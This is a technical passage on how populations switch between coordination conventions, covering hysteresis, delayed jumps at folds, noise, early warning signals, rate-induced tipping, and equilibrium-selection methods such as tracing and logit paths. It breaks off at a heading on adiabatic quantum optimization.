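The potential gives the locations of the minima, but a rule is still needed for when the system moves from one to another. Catastrophe theorists call this rule a convention. Fernández and Fort (2009), in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, define the two common ones. Under the Maxwell convention, the system always occupies the deepest minimum. Under the delay convention, it stays in its current minimum until that minimum disappears. In the two-convention game at β = 4, the Maxwell convention puts the switch at b = 0 in both directions, with no hysteresis. The delay convention puts it at b = 0.27 as b rises and at b = −0.27 as b falls.

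In *Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman describes a toy that follows the delay convention. Two rubber bands hold a cardboard disk that turns on a pivot. Moving the free end of one band creates a second resting position, which then comes to have less tension than the first. The disk stays in the first position because turning would initially stretch the bands further, and it swings to the second only when the first disappears.

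Three conditions justify the delay convention. The system must respond only to the slope where it stands. It must also settle quickly compared with the drift in the parameter, so Diener and Poston, in *On the Perfect Delay Convention or the Revolt of the Slaved Variables*, start from systems whose distance from a minimum decays exponentially. Finally, random disturbances must be too small or too rare to carry the system over the ridge in the time available. The Maxwell convention instead requires disturbances to carry the system between valleys many times while the parameter barely changes.

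Fernández and Fort suggest that faster change in the parameters also favours the Maxwell convention. This is hard to accept, because faster change leaves less time for a disturbance to move the system to the deeper minimum.

Water usually boils and condenses at the same temperature, as the Maxwell convention requires, because molecules interact with their neighbours, so a small bubble of vapour can form in one place and grow. In the two-convention game everybody responds to the whole population, so a local cluster of New users has no advantage and the entire population must cross the ridge together. Zeeman attributes water's behaviour to averaging over many particles, but averaging isn't enough, since a million people playing the two-convention game also average over many individuals and still stay at Old.

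Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2010), in *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games*, study populations between these cases, in which players give more weight to those nearby. One convention can then spread behind a moving front. If people in the two-convention game give more weight to those nearby, symmetry keeps a front between a New region and an Old region still at b = 0, and the front advances into Old once b is positive. A spread-out population can therefore switch soon after the crossing point, provided a large enough patch of New exists somewhere. The switch itself may take a long time, and Hwang and colleagues observe an extremely slow move to the better equilibrium when people copy their neighbours instead of working out a best reply.

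Without such a patch, spatial structure may not be enough. Fernández and Fort simulated a harvested species on a grid of cells with varying conditions. As harvesting rose, the population stayed at high biomass until the fold, although more movement between cells narrowed the hysteresis loop. They then cut the environment's average carrying capacity from 7.5 to 6 and let it recover slowly. The system collapsed early and was in the deeper minimum by the time it reached the crossing point. They interpreted this as a change from delay to Maxwell behavior. But they made the cut at a harvesting rate of 1.68, and by their formula the high-biomass state at a capacity of 6 ends at about 1.69. The cut had therefore brought the system almost to a fold, which may explain the collapse better than any tendency to settle in the deepest minimum.

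### Going round the critical point

On a plot of noise against b, the first-order transitions form a line along b = 0, from zero noise to 0.5, the tip of the cusp. Physicists call such an endpoint a critical point, and the line between liquid and gas has one too. Zeeman notes that a liquid can become a gas without boiling if its temperature and pressure change along a path around that point. In this respect, changing conventions is more like boiling than freezing, because no such path is known between liquid water and ice.

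The detour round the cusp from Old to New works because the population never has to leave a valley. At b = −0.1 and a noise of 0.25, a population near Old has just over 1% using New. Raising the noise to 0.6 removes the second valley and moves the first, and the share using New rises to 31%. Moving b to 0.1 raises the share to 69%, and returning the noise to 0.25 raises it to nearly 99%.

The detour lowers the average payoff along the way. Halfway along, at b = 0, half the population uses each convention and the average payoff is 0.5 (leaving out e), compared with 0.96 in either valley at the original noise level. A rise in b alone never leads onto this route; something else has to make people's choices less uniform.

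### The deepest minimum can be the wrong one

Antonov and colleagues stress that a physical system settles by lowering its free energy, while equilibrium in a game comes from balancing individual interests. Both can lead to the same equation, but that does not mean the deepest minimum is good for anyone.

At b = −0.1 with e = 0.5, people near New average 1.32 and people near Old 0.98, yet Old has the deeper valley. A population at New is therefore metastable, and strong enough random disturbances would eventually move it to Old and mostly keep it there. In this range, people are better off under the delay convention than under the Maxwell convention. Settling into the deepest valley is a cure for lock-in only if private incentives and the common interest favor the same outcome.

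Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, gives a potential for a network game in which each player adopts a product once a fraction θ of their neighbours has done so. The sign convention is reversed here, so a higher potential means a more stable equilibrium. If each of N players has k neighbours and the same θ, universal adoption has a potential of Nk(1/2 − θ) and no adoption has a potential of zero. Universal adoption is therefore the more stable of the two only when θ is below 1/2, although everyone earns more from it for any θ below 1.

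Dall'Asta's networks also show that having only two stable outcomes is a special case. When thresholds vary, the number of stable outcomes with low or middling adoption can grow exponentially with the number of players. Populations that always choose best replies get stuck in these outcomes, even where universal adoption has the highest potential.

### Finite populations have no sharp transition

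For logit choice in a game with a potential, the long-run share of time spent in each state has an explicit formula. In the two-convention game with N people, this share is roughly proportional to exp(−NβV/2). With β = 4 and b = 0.01, just past the crossing point, a population of ten spends about 60% of its time near New, and a population of a hundred about 98%. As b passes through zero, the long-run average moves smoothly from Old to New over a range that narrows in proportion to 1/N, so a true jump occurs only in the limit of an infinite population.

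Ten people switch often enough to follow the Maxwell convention, though their transition is blurred. With a hundred people the transition is fairly sharp, but by the same formula they would wait trillions of rounds of revision for a first switch. The crossing point is therefore a good guide to the very long-run average, but not to what a large, well-mixed population will do in any particular century. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) lists the Curie–Weiss game, in which every player wants to match every other, among the games where long-lived states of this kind have been proved to exist.

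### Games without a potential

Nolting and Abbott note that systems with more than one variable almost never have a potential. Harré and colleagues give a test for whether a game with a payoff matrix has one. For any three actions, the payoffs of the first against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first must add up to the same total as when the three are taken in the opposite order.

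Rock–paper–scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, fails this test. The sum is 3 in one direction around the cycle and −3 in the other. A population moving around the cycle could keep going "downhill" and still return to where it began, which is impossible on any landscape.

According to Harré and colleagues, René Thom answered this objection by saying that near any attractor there is a function that decreases toward it. This doesn't help much in choosing between two equilibria, because each has its own function with its own arbitrary zero, so their depths can't be compared. The local functions also need not show the folds and cusps of catastrophe theory.

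The Freidlin–Wentzell quasi-potential is a better replacement. It measures how improbable it is for random choices to take the system from an equilibrium to another state. Each path between them has an action, which is zero if the path follows the average motion and otherwise depends on how improbable the necessary run of choices is. The quasi-potential is the smallest action of any such path. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) works this out for large populations, where the probability of following a path falls roughly as exp(−N × action). For logit choice in a potential game with one equilibrium that attracts every starting point, it proves that the quasi-potential of a state equals the drop in a potential which, for the two-convention game, is −βV/2 plus a constant. The quasi-potential therefore agrees with the ordinary landscape in that case.

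With two equilibria, one can define the crossing point as the parameter value at which both are equally hard to leave. This definition does not require a potential. Nolting and Abbott use a numerical version for a plankton model that has two stable states but no ordinary potential.

Antonov and colleagues study a game in which each switch temporarily makes everyone reconsider more often. The state now has two variables, the share using each option and the current rate of reconsidering, and the dynamics have no potential. The most likely path up to the ridge is no longer the mirror image of the path down the other side, and people reconsider most often near the ridge. Even so, in the long run the barrier to crossing is exactly as high as it was without the feedback.

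That won't hold for every change to the model, because the quasi-potential depends on both people's average behavior and how they deviate from it. Two models of people's mistakes can imply the same average motion but different values of b at the crossing point. The folds are the same in both models because they depend only on the average motion.

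## How the speed of change affects the jump

The S-curve applies when people finish adjusting to each value of b before b changes further. In practice, b keeps changing while they are still responding to earlier values, so the population jumps later than the curve predicts. In some models, a fast enough change also makes a population jump while its equilibrium still exists.

### Three timescales

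Suppose each person reconsiders at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and then chooses by the logit rule. In a large population m then follows

dm/dt = tanh(β(m + b)/2) − m

while b rises at a constant rate ε. If people reconsider about once a year, one unit is a year and ε is the yearly rise in b.

Whether hysteresis appears depends on how three times compare. The adjustment time is how long a small disturbance takes to fade. At β = 4 and b = 0, a disturbance near Old loses about 63% of its size in 1.2 time units. The drift time is how long b takes to change substantially. At ε = 0.001, b takes about 530 time units to move from one fold to the other. The escape time is how long random choices take to carry the population over the ridge, and it grows exponentially with the number of people.

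Ezraty, Levin and Gat (2023), in *Universality and hysteresis in slow sweeping of bifurcations*, call a change adiabatic if it is much slower than any of the system's own motions. When the system has two valleys, this definition leaves unclear whether a rare escape from one to the other counts as one of those motions. Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, avoid the ambiguity by specifying that the drift they study is much slower than adjustment within a valley but much faster than escape when the ridge is at its highest.

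Hysteresis occurs in the middle range, where b drifts more slowly than people adjust but faster than the population escapes its current equilibrium. The delay convention is roughly right there. If b drifts faster than people adjust, the loop reflects only their slow adjustment, which Bernstein's test is meant to exclude. If b drifts more slowly than the population escapes, the Maxwell convention applies and the loop closes.

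Slowing the drift therefore does not by itself bring a population to the better equilibrium. A large population at β = 4 leaves Old at b = 0.29 if ε is 0.001 and at b = 0.27 if ε is a thousand times smaller. It cannot switch at the crossing point, b = 0, unless the drift is slow enough for escapes to occur. The expected escape time falls as the ridge shrinks, so a finite population tends to jump where that time is about as short as the drift time. Slowing the drift moves the jump back towards b = 0, but only a little, because the escape time rises steeply with the height of the ridge.

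*Ergodicity Breaking and Scaling Relations for Finite-Time First-Order Phase Transition* (2024) finds a similar divide in a driven physical system by measuring the excess work, the extra energy required because the parameter changes at a finite speed v. The excess work is proportional to v in small systems, which can still move between states, and to v^(2/3) in large ones, which stay trapped.

### The lag and the delayed jump

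Before the fold, the population lags slightly behind the moving equilibrium. The lag is roughly the equilibrium's speed divided by the recovery rate (the inverse of the adjustment time). Berglund (1999) reviews the general theorem in *Dynamic bifurcations*: the lag is proportional to ε as long as the recovery rate stays away from zero. At ε = 0.001, use of New is less than 0.1 percentage points below its equilibrium value at b = 0.2 and about 0.4 points below at b = 0.25.

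The recovery rate, 1 − 2βx(1 − x), falls to zero at the fold. The S-curve also becomes vertical there, so as the fold approaches, the equilibrium moves faster and faster while the population responds more and more slowly. The change therefore stops being adiabatic close enough to the fold, however small ε is. Ezraty and colleagues make this point about other kinds of bifurcation, and it holds here for the same reason. For example, when b reaches 0.266 at ε = 0.001, about 12% of the population uses New, compared with 14.6% at the equilibrium.

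Just past the fold, the fraction choosing New exceeds the fraction using it by very little, so the population leaves slowly. To find out how slowly, let y be the distance of m from its value at the fold and let δ be the distance of b from the fold. For small y and δ, the equation of motion becomes

dy/dt = δ + a·y², with a = (β/2)√(1 − 2/β)

At β = 4, a is √2. If time is measured from the moment b passes the fold, δ = εt. Suppose the passage takes a time of about T, in which y changes by about Y. The three terms are then of similar size when

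Y/T ≈ εT ≈ aY²

Solving for T gives T = (aε)^(−1/3). During that time b moves by εT = a^(−1/3) ε^(2/3), so the delay in b grows as the two-thirds power of the drift rate ε.

The scaling argument leaves out a numerical constant. Breban, Nusse and Ott (2018), in *Scaling Properties of Saddle-Node Bifurcations on Fractal Basin Boundaries*, solve the same equation exactly with Airy functions, a standard pair of functions that also appear in optics. Their solution goes to infinity at t = 2.338(aε)^(−1/3), where −2.338 is the largest zero of the Airy function Ai. The delay is therefore

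delay in b ≈ 2.338 a^(−1/3) ε^(2/3)

or 2.08 ε^(2/3) at β = 4. Of course m cannot become infinite, but the formula marks the moment when the population has left the neighbourhood of the fold and is moving quickly. Solving the full equation numerically, with the jump dated to when half the population uses New, gives similar delays:

| Rise in b per unit of time | Delay in b, from the formula | Delay in b, full equation | Time after the fold, full equation |
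|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.080 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 0.0043 | 43 |

Slower drift therefore makes the delay smaller when measured in b but longer in time. By the formula, a drift a thousand times slower makes the delay 100 times smaller in b and ten times longer in time. In the earlier example, b rose by 0.01 a year and took about 27 years to get from the crossing point to the fold. If people reconsider once a year on average, another 8 years pass before half of them use New.

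With only two conventions, a population that has lost Old can only go to New. When there are several other stable states, the speed of the drift may also affect the destination. Breban and colleagues study systems in which the vanishing equilibrium lies on a finely interwoven border between two other basins. Tiny changes in the drift rate then switch the outcome between them, and a little noise can do the same. The time to reach the new state still follows the simple law. In their simulations, it varied as the drift rate to the power −0.31, close to the predicted −1/3.

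### Noise can bring the jump forward

Random deviations tend to make the jump happen earlier, because they can carry the population over a low ridge before the ridge disappears. In *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis*, Berglund and Gentz (2001) prove how the timing depends on the drift rate ε and the noise strength σ for a particle in a landscape with two valleys, pushed back and forth by a slow force. If σ is well below √ε, the particle typically jumps after the fold, with a delay of order ε^(2/3). If σ is well above √ε, it typically jumps before the fold, at a distance of order σ^(4/3), and the drift rate hardly matters.

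The power 4/3 arises because the height of the ridge near a fold shrinks as the distance to the fold raised to the power 3/2, and noise readily carries the particle across once that height is comparable to σ². *Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing* (2014) gives the same threshold, and noise significantly advances the jump when its size is of the order of the square root of the drift rate.

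In the two-convention game, the noise comes from randomness in the individual choices of N people. Near the fold at β = 4, σ² is about 1/N, so the threshold population size is roughly N = 1/ε. If b rises by 0.001 per unit of time, a population of 100,000 should jump after the fold and a group of 50 should jump before it.

Experiments on materials show how much the scaling can vary. In *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent*, Kundu, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied a film of neodymium nickelate (NdNiO₃) less than 6 nanometres thick, which turns from a metal into an insulator at about 145 K on cooling and back at about 160 K on heating. They changed the temperature at rates from 0.2 to 50 K per minute and measured how far the transitions moved. The shift grew as the rate to the power 0.31 on cooling and 0.36 on heating. Both exponents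 are about half the value of 2/3 predicted by the noise-free theory.

Kundu and colleagues then simulated a noisy system with a fold. The exponent was close to 2/3 without noise and fell steadily to about 0.2 as they added it. The film's exponent matched a simulation with noise equal to about 2% of the field at which the valley disappears. This match makes noise a plausible explanation but is not a direct measurement of noise in the film. The fitted exponent also depends strongly on the transition temperature assumed for infinitely slow change, which is hard to identify because real transitions are never perfectly sharp.

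The gradually falling exponent in the simulations need not conflict with Berglund and Gentz's theorem, which has no such exponent. The theorem describes the limits of weak and strong noise, while the simulations cover a thousandfold range of drift rates at moderate noise. Over that range, a curve that bends slowly between a two-thirds power and almost no dependence on speed could look like a single power law. An exponent of 2/3 is therefore a reasonable guess for a human population only if the population is large and its random disturbances are weak.

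### Slow recovery as a warning

The slowdown near a fold can also serve as a warning. As the valley flattens, the population takes longer to recover from each disturbance, a pattern called critical slowing down. Successive observations then resemble each other more, and fluctuations grow because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded. For a steady stream of small outside disturbances, Berglund and Gentz show that the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the recovery rate. At β = 4, a population near Old would show the following signs:

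| b | Recovery time | Correlation between observations one unit apart | Size of fluctuations relative to b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 0.26 | 5.5 | 0.83 | 2.1 |

The signs strengthen quickly just before the fold, but nothing in the table marks the crossing point at b = 0. Someone who monitors recovery from small disturbances can learn that Old is about to become unsustainable, but not that New's valley has become deeper than Old's, because those disturbances never reach New's valley.

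In a population spread out in space, this gap matters more, because a large enough patch of New can take over soon after the crossing point. Weissmann and Shnerb (2015), in *Predicting catastrophic shifts*, argue that disturbances usually create such patches in ecosystems that can be either vegetated or bare, such as drylands, so the shift should come while both states still recover quickly. They propose tracking patches instead of recovery speed. In their simulations of a system with two stable states, large patches of vegetation tended to grow and small ones to shrink, and the size needed for growth increased as conditions worsened. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* suggests a related test: clearing a patch entirely and measuring how fast its surroundings refill it. The result depends on the patch's size and how much it exchanges with its neighbours, so comparisons are meaningful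 only if both stay the same.

Slow recovery also produces false alarms because, as Weissmann and Shnerb point out, it occurs before smooth, reversible transitions too. In the two-convention game at β = 2, the recovery rate falls to zero at b = 0 although there is no fold. *Early warning signals* (2013) therefore cautions against applying the usual signals to an unfamiliar system before establishing that a fold is the likely mechanism.

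Even where the mechanism is right, an observer may have little time to collect evidence. At ε = 0.001, b takes 66 time units to get from 0.2 to the fold, but the population recovers so slowly over this stretch that it covers only about 25 recovery times. The observer would have to estimate a rising correlation from roughly 25 independent fluctuations. If chance carries the population over the ridge earlier, there may be no clear slowdown to detect. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) describes the value of these signals for such noise-driven switches as a matter of debate.

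### When fast change itself causes a jump

Besides responding with a delay, a population can fail to keep up through rate-induced tipping. This happens when a system ends up in another basin because a parameter changed too fast, although its original equilibrium stayed stable throughout. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) contrasts this with tipping at a fold, which happens however slowly the parameter passes a critical value. In rate-induced tipping, the parameter must exceed a critical speed but need not pass a critical value. One of the paper's examples is a type of nerve cell that does not fire when the voltage rises slowly to a high level but fires when it rises fast enough.

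Rate-induced tipping can occur when the border of a basin moves past a place that the equilibrium occupied earlier, because a system still near that place is then on the wrong side. In *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2015) define forward basin stability as the condition that, at every moment, the equilibrium's current basin contains all the equilibrium's earlier positions. They prove that this condition rules out rate-induced tipping at any speed for a system with one variable that changes continuously. Such a system lags somewhere among the equilibrium's earlier positions, which are all in the current basin, so it keeps moving towards the equilibrium.

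The two-convention game meets the condition when b rises, because the equilibrium near Old and the border move towards each other. A population that lags behind the equilibrium is therefore further from the border than one that keeps up. At β = 4, a population with 2.1% using New at b = 0 would stay with Old even if b rose to 0.25 at once, because the border would then be at 20.7%.

No change in b within the bistable range can cause rate-induced tipping in this game, even if b goes back and forth. At β = 4, the equilibrium near Old is always below 14.6% and the border is always above 14.6%. Ashwin and colleagues find the same in a simple climate model with two parameters, where changing either alone cannot cause rate-induced tipping but changing both together can.

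The same is true of the two-convention game if the precision β changes along with b. Suppose β rises from 3 to 10 while b rises in step from 0.1 to 0.58, as might happen if people became much better informed about their options just as New improved. An equilibrium near Old exists along the whole path. The share using New at this equilibrium falls from 12.4% to 2.3%, since people make fewer mistakes. But the border falls from 34% to 10%, which is below the equilibrium's initial 12.4%.

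If the change is slow, use of New declines to 2.3% and the population stays with Old. If it is sudden, 12.4% of the population is still using New when the border reaches 10%, so use of New grows until nearly everyone has switched. Fast change takes the population to the better equilibrium here because the improvement comes before the people using New by mistake correct themselves.

Monitoring recovery would be misleading here. Along the path, the recovery rate at the equilibrium near Old rises from about 0.35 to 0.54, so the population seems to become more stable, while the distance to the border shrinks from 21 percentage points to 8. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which compressing a basin can make its valley steeper, and fluctuations and correlations fall even though a switch is becoming more likely.

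Forward basin stability gives less protection in systems with more variables, such as a game between two populations or one in which people also form habits. In these systems, a state that lags can leave the line of earlier equilibria and reach the basin's border from another direction. Wieczorek and colleagues note that the critical speed can even be slower than the system's own recovery if a small change in the parameter moves the equilibrium a long way. Ashwin and colleagues construct a system that tips at intermediate speeds but follows its equilibrium when the change is slower or faster, so faster change is not always more dangerous.

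*Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2019) shows by example that changing in discrete steps can also remove the protection, even with a single variable. The two-convention game keeps the protection if everyone reconsiders at the same time, because having more users of New in one round never leads to fewer in the next. A population at or below 14.6% therefore cannot cross the border while b stays below the fold.

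## Why local search stays at the worse equilibrium

Once b is above zero, New is the better convention by both payoff dominance and risk dominance, but a population at Old stays there until the fold. It stays because everyone moves by small steps and takes a step only if it helps immediately. Computer scientists call this local search, and it stops at any state that no small step improves. Larger steps and deliberately chosen paths can reach a better state, but each needs something that a drifting population usually lacks.

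### One step at a time

Best reply, gradient ascent and replicator dynamics are all forms of local search. Under best reply, people reconsider one at a time and pick whichever convention currently pays more. Under gradient ascent, each person uses New with some probability and changes it in proportion to the payoff gained by doing so. In the two-convention game, these two rules and the replicator equation are:

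- best reply: choose New if 2x − 1 + b > 0
- gradient ascent: a person's probability of using New changes at the rate 2x − 1 + b
- replicator dynamics: dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1 + b)

All three rules depend on New's payoff advantage at the current share x, but not on its payoff at any other share. When fewer than (1 − b)/2 of the population use New, the advantage is negative and every rule leads back to Old.

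At b = 0.5, a lone switcher from Old earns 0.5 instead of 1, but if everyone switched, each would earn 1.5. If a share s of the population switches together, each switcher earns s + 0.5 and each person who stays earns 1 − s. Once s is above a quarter, the switchers earn more than those who stay, so they have no reason to go back and the others have a reason to follow.

However, a group of just over a quarter earns only about 0.75 each, which is less than the 1 its members earned before. A group gains immediately only if s is above a half. A group between a quarter and a half of the population can start the switch, but its members must accept a temporary loss and trust the others to follow.

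| b | Change for a lone switcher | Group needed for New to pay more than Old | Group needed for its members to gain at once | Change for each if all switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 50% | no group gains | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 40% | 80% | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 25% | 50% | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 5% | 10% | +0.9 |

Even an unselfish person who weighed everyone's payoffs equally would stay with Old, and so would a planner who changed the share in small steps. A lone switcher loses 1 − b and makes Old slightly less useful to everyone else, which lowers their payoffs by about 1 in total. The sum of all payoffs falls by about 2 − b, or 1.5 at b = 0.5. If wider use of New also benefits everyone, with e = 0.5, the sum still falls by 1.

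A lone switcher also cannot tell when b passes the crossing point. The loss from switching is 1.01 at b = −0.01 and 0.99 at b = 0.01, and reaches zero only at b = 1. Switching alone also does not show how much New would pay with many users. Suppose New pays kx + b, where k measures how much its users benefit from each other. At b = 0.2, a lone user earns 0.2 whether k is 1 or 0.4, but universal use would pay 1.2 if k is 1 and 0.6 if k is 0.4. The crossing point is at b = 0 when k is 1 and at b = 0.3 when k is 0.4. A small trial group could estimate k from how its payoff rises with its size, but only by measuring a very small change and assuming that the trend continues up to full adoption.

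### Moving together

Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, which van Damme describes, allows steps of any size. In a strong equilibrium, no group can change its actions together in a way that benefits all its members. In the two-convention game with e below 1, as soon as New is payoff-dominant, New is a strong equilibrium and Old is not. A population that could make any mutually beneficial joint move would therefore switch at b = −e, before both the crossing point and the fold.

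Finding such a move can be hard. A population of 100 contains about 2.4 × 10²³ groups of 25. In the two-convention game, any of these groups works because everyone is interchangeable, but if people deal mainly with particular contacts, it matters who moves.

Many games also have no strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gains by defecting alone, and two players who both defect gain by switching to cooperation together, so no outcome is a strong equilibrium. Coalition-proof equilibrium is a weaker concept that counts only joint moves that no smaller group among the movers would want to break. It always exists in games with two players, but not always in games with more.

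Joint moves can also undo good agreements. In van Damme's example, one of three players can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let the other two choose together. One of their choices gives everyone 2, and another gives the two of them 3 each and the first player nothing. Everyone would be better off with 2 than with 1, but if the other two get to choose, they do better by taking 3 each. A first player who foresees this ends the game, so everyone gets 1.

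Talking is the simplest way to arrange a joint move. Aumann objected that a hunter who means to play safe would still urge others to cooperate. This objection applies to the two conventions only if e is above 1, because a person who keeps using Old earns 1 − x + e·x, which then rises with the number of New users. The stag hunt has e = 5/3, so the objection applies there. With e = 0.5, someone who plans to stay with Old is worse off when others leave, so they have no reason to urge others to switch. A call to switch is then good evidence that the caller intends to switch too.

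Listeners must still expect enough others to act on the call to move the population into New's basin. In a large population, private conversations may do little to create that expectation. Van Damme quotes Harsanyi and Selten's conclusion that free communication might not help unless payoff dominance is part of the players' idea of rationality from the start.

A contract can replace trust with enforcement. Van Damme defines noncooperative games as those with no outside means of enforcing agreements, so a contract changes the game. Suppose that b = 0.5 and people can sign a promise to use New that binds only if at least half the population signs. Signing is then never worse than not signing, because signers lose nothing if too few people sign, and if enough do, each signer earns at least 1, as before, and at least 0.5 more than people who stay with Old.

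Even so, it is an equilibrium for nobody to sign, because a single signature almost never matters. If signing takes any effort, each person strictly prefers not to sign when nobody else does, so the population has a new coordination problem. The contract also needs someone who can check what people use and penalize those who break their promise, but only until half the population has switched, because after that nobody gains by going back.

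### The tracing procedure

Another approach is to start from an easier problem with an obvious solution and gradually change it into the real game, following the solution as it changes. Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure does this by starting from each player's prior, a provisional estimate of what the others will do. As t goes from 0 to 1, a player's payoff is t times the payoff against the others' actual plans plus (1 − t) times the payoff against the prior. At t = 0 each player plays a best reply to the prior, and at t = 1 they play the real game.

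If everyone in the two-convention game starts with the prior that a share p will use New, New's advantage at stage t is

t(2x − 1 + b) + (1 − t)(2p − 1 + b)

If p is above (1 − b)/2, everyone plans to use New at t = 0. Both terms remain positive as t rises, so the procedure ends at New. By the same argument, it ends at Old if p is below (1 − b)/2. Tracing therefore selects the equilibrium whose basin contains the prior. If the prior is current behaviour, the procedure selects Old for a population already at Old.

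Harsanyi and Selten instead derive the prior from the game. Each player assigns probability z to the others all using New and 1 − z to their all using Old, and plans to use New if z is above the border, (1 − b)/2. Nobody knows anyone else's z, so everyone treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They therefore expect a share (1 + b)/2 to use New, and this is the prior. It is above the border exactly when b is positive, so tracing ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. At b = −0.2, the prior is 40% and the border is 60%, so tracing ends at Old, even if e = 0.5 makes New better for everyone.

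When two players have different priors, their plans may conflict at first. In van Damme's stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice if the other player cooperates with probability above 2/3. Suppose Anna expects Ben to cooperate with probability 0.8, and Ben expects Anna to cooperate with probability 0.5. At first, Anna plans to cooperate and Ben plans to play safe. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's actual plan. Anna switches at t = 1/6, before Ben would have switched at t = 1/3, and both play safe from then on. With priors of 0.9 and 0.6, Ben switches first and both cooperate.

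For some priors both would change at the same moment, and the path then splits. A variant, the logarithmic tracing procedure, adds a small penalty for giving any action a probability near zero, and it always selects a single equilibrium. But the result depends heavily on the prior, as Harsanyi notes in the 1975 paper where he proposed tracing. Liu (2011) shows in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure* that every Nash equilibrium is the end point for some prior, so tracing selects a unique equilibrium only because Harsanyi and Selten also fix the prior.

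### The logit path

The branch of logit equilibria that McKelvey and Palfrey use for selection starts from random choice instead of from a prior. To follow it in the two-convention game, keep b fixed and solve the equilibrium condition for the precision:

β = ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)) / (m + b)

where m is again 2x − 1. At b = 0.5, β rises from zero to infinity as m goes from 0 to 1. This is the path from random choice to New. Between m = −0.5 and m = 0 the formula gives a negative β, so there are no equilibria. Below m = −0.5, β is positive again. It has a minimum of about 7.2, where 7.5% use New, and goes to infinity both as m approaches −1 and as it approaches −0.5.

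Old therefore lies on a separate branch, which connects it to the mixed equilibrium at 25% and never meets the path from random choice. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which every branch except the one that starts at random choice joins two Nash equilibria. Each of these branches must therefore turn back at some finite precision.

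The path from random choice gives these shares using New:

| β | b = 0.5 | b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 13% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.9% |

The path goes to New when b is positive and to Old when b is negative, so it ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The extra benefit e does not appear in the formula, so at b = −0.2 the path ends at Old even when New is payoff-dominant.

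Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) shows that a computer can follow these branches efficiently, and likens the path to Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure. It also concludes that the branch from random choice leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) show that it need not when the players' payoffs differ.

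Suppose one player would lose 9 and the other 1 by deviating alone from the first of two equilibria, while they would lose 4 and 2.5 by deviating alone from the second. The second is risk-dominant, because risk dominance compares the products of these losses, 9 and 10. Yet the logit path ends at the first equilibrium. The player with more at stake responds to payoffs at a lower precision and moves towards the first equilibrium, and the other player then follows. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, obtain essentially the same selection as Zhang and Hofbauer for many other kinds of noise.

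A computer can also follow paths that no population could. Bland and Turocy note that even the branch from random choice sometimes turns back, so that β falls for a while along the curve. A program can follow this stretch, where the equilibria may be unstable, by measuring progress as distance along the curve. A population whose choices were steadily becoming more precise would jump to another equilibrium at the turn. At b = 0 the path also forks at β = 2, the tip of the cusp. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) discusses the difficulties that such points cause for McKelvey and Palfrey's procedure.

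Researchers are still developing path-following methods for computing equilibria. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) extends path-following to games in which players move in turn. It describes play by sequences of actions instead of complete plans, because the number of sequences grows in proportion to the size of the game, while the number of plans can grow exponentially.

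### Simulated annealing

In optimization, the usual remedy for local search getting stuck is to accept some steps that make the solution worse. Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling that removes defects from metal or glass, starts with any candidate solution and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the objective by D with probability exp(−D/T), where T is an artificial temperature. For D = 2, this probability is about 14% at T = 1 and about 0.03% at T = 0.25. The program lowers T gradually, so it first explores widely and later settles near one local optimum.

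The program finds the lowest-cost solution if it cools slowly enough, but this can take impractically long. Suppose one solution has cost 0 and a broad valley elsewhere contains 2⁵⁰ solutions of cost 10. At temperature T, the broad valley has total weight 2⁵⁰ exp(−10/T), compared with 1 for the best solution. The two weights are equal at T of about 0.29. Above that temperature, the program is almost always in the broad valley because it contains so many solutions. Below it, the best solution is more likely in the long run, but the program is still in the broad valley and now rarely accepts steps that raise the cost. This is a first-order transition with temperature as the changing parameter.

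The two-convention game has no such trap if b stays fixed. When people reconsider one at a time by the logit rule and the noise slowly falls, the process is a form of simulated annealing on the game's potential. Starting from high noise at b = 0.5, the population ends at New. If the population settled on Old when b was negative, the noise is already low, and a later rise in b does not increase it.

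### Adiabatic quantum optimization

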